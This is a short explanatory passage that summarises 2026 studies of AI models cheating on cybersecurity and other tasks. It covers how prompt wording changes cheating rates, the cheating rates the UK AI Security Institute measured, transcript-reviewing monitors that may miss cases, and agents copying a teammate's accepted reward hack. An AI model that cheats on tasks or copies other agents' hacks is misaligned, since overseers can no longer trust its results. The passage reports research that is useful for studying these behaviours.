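The instructions also affect the result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% through stricter prompt wording alone, although this made four models cheat more. In separate cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its rates as lower bounds because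 the model that reviews the transcripts may miss some cases.

All these figures may also understate cheating when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.
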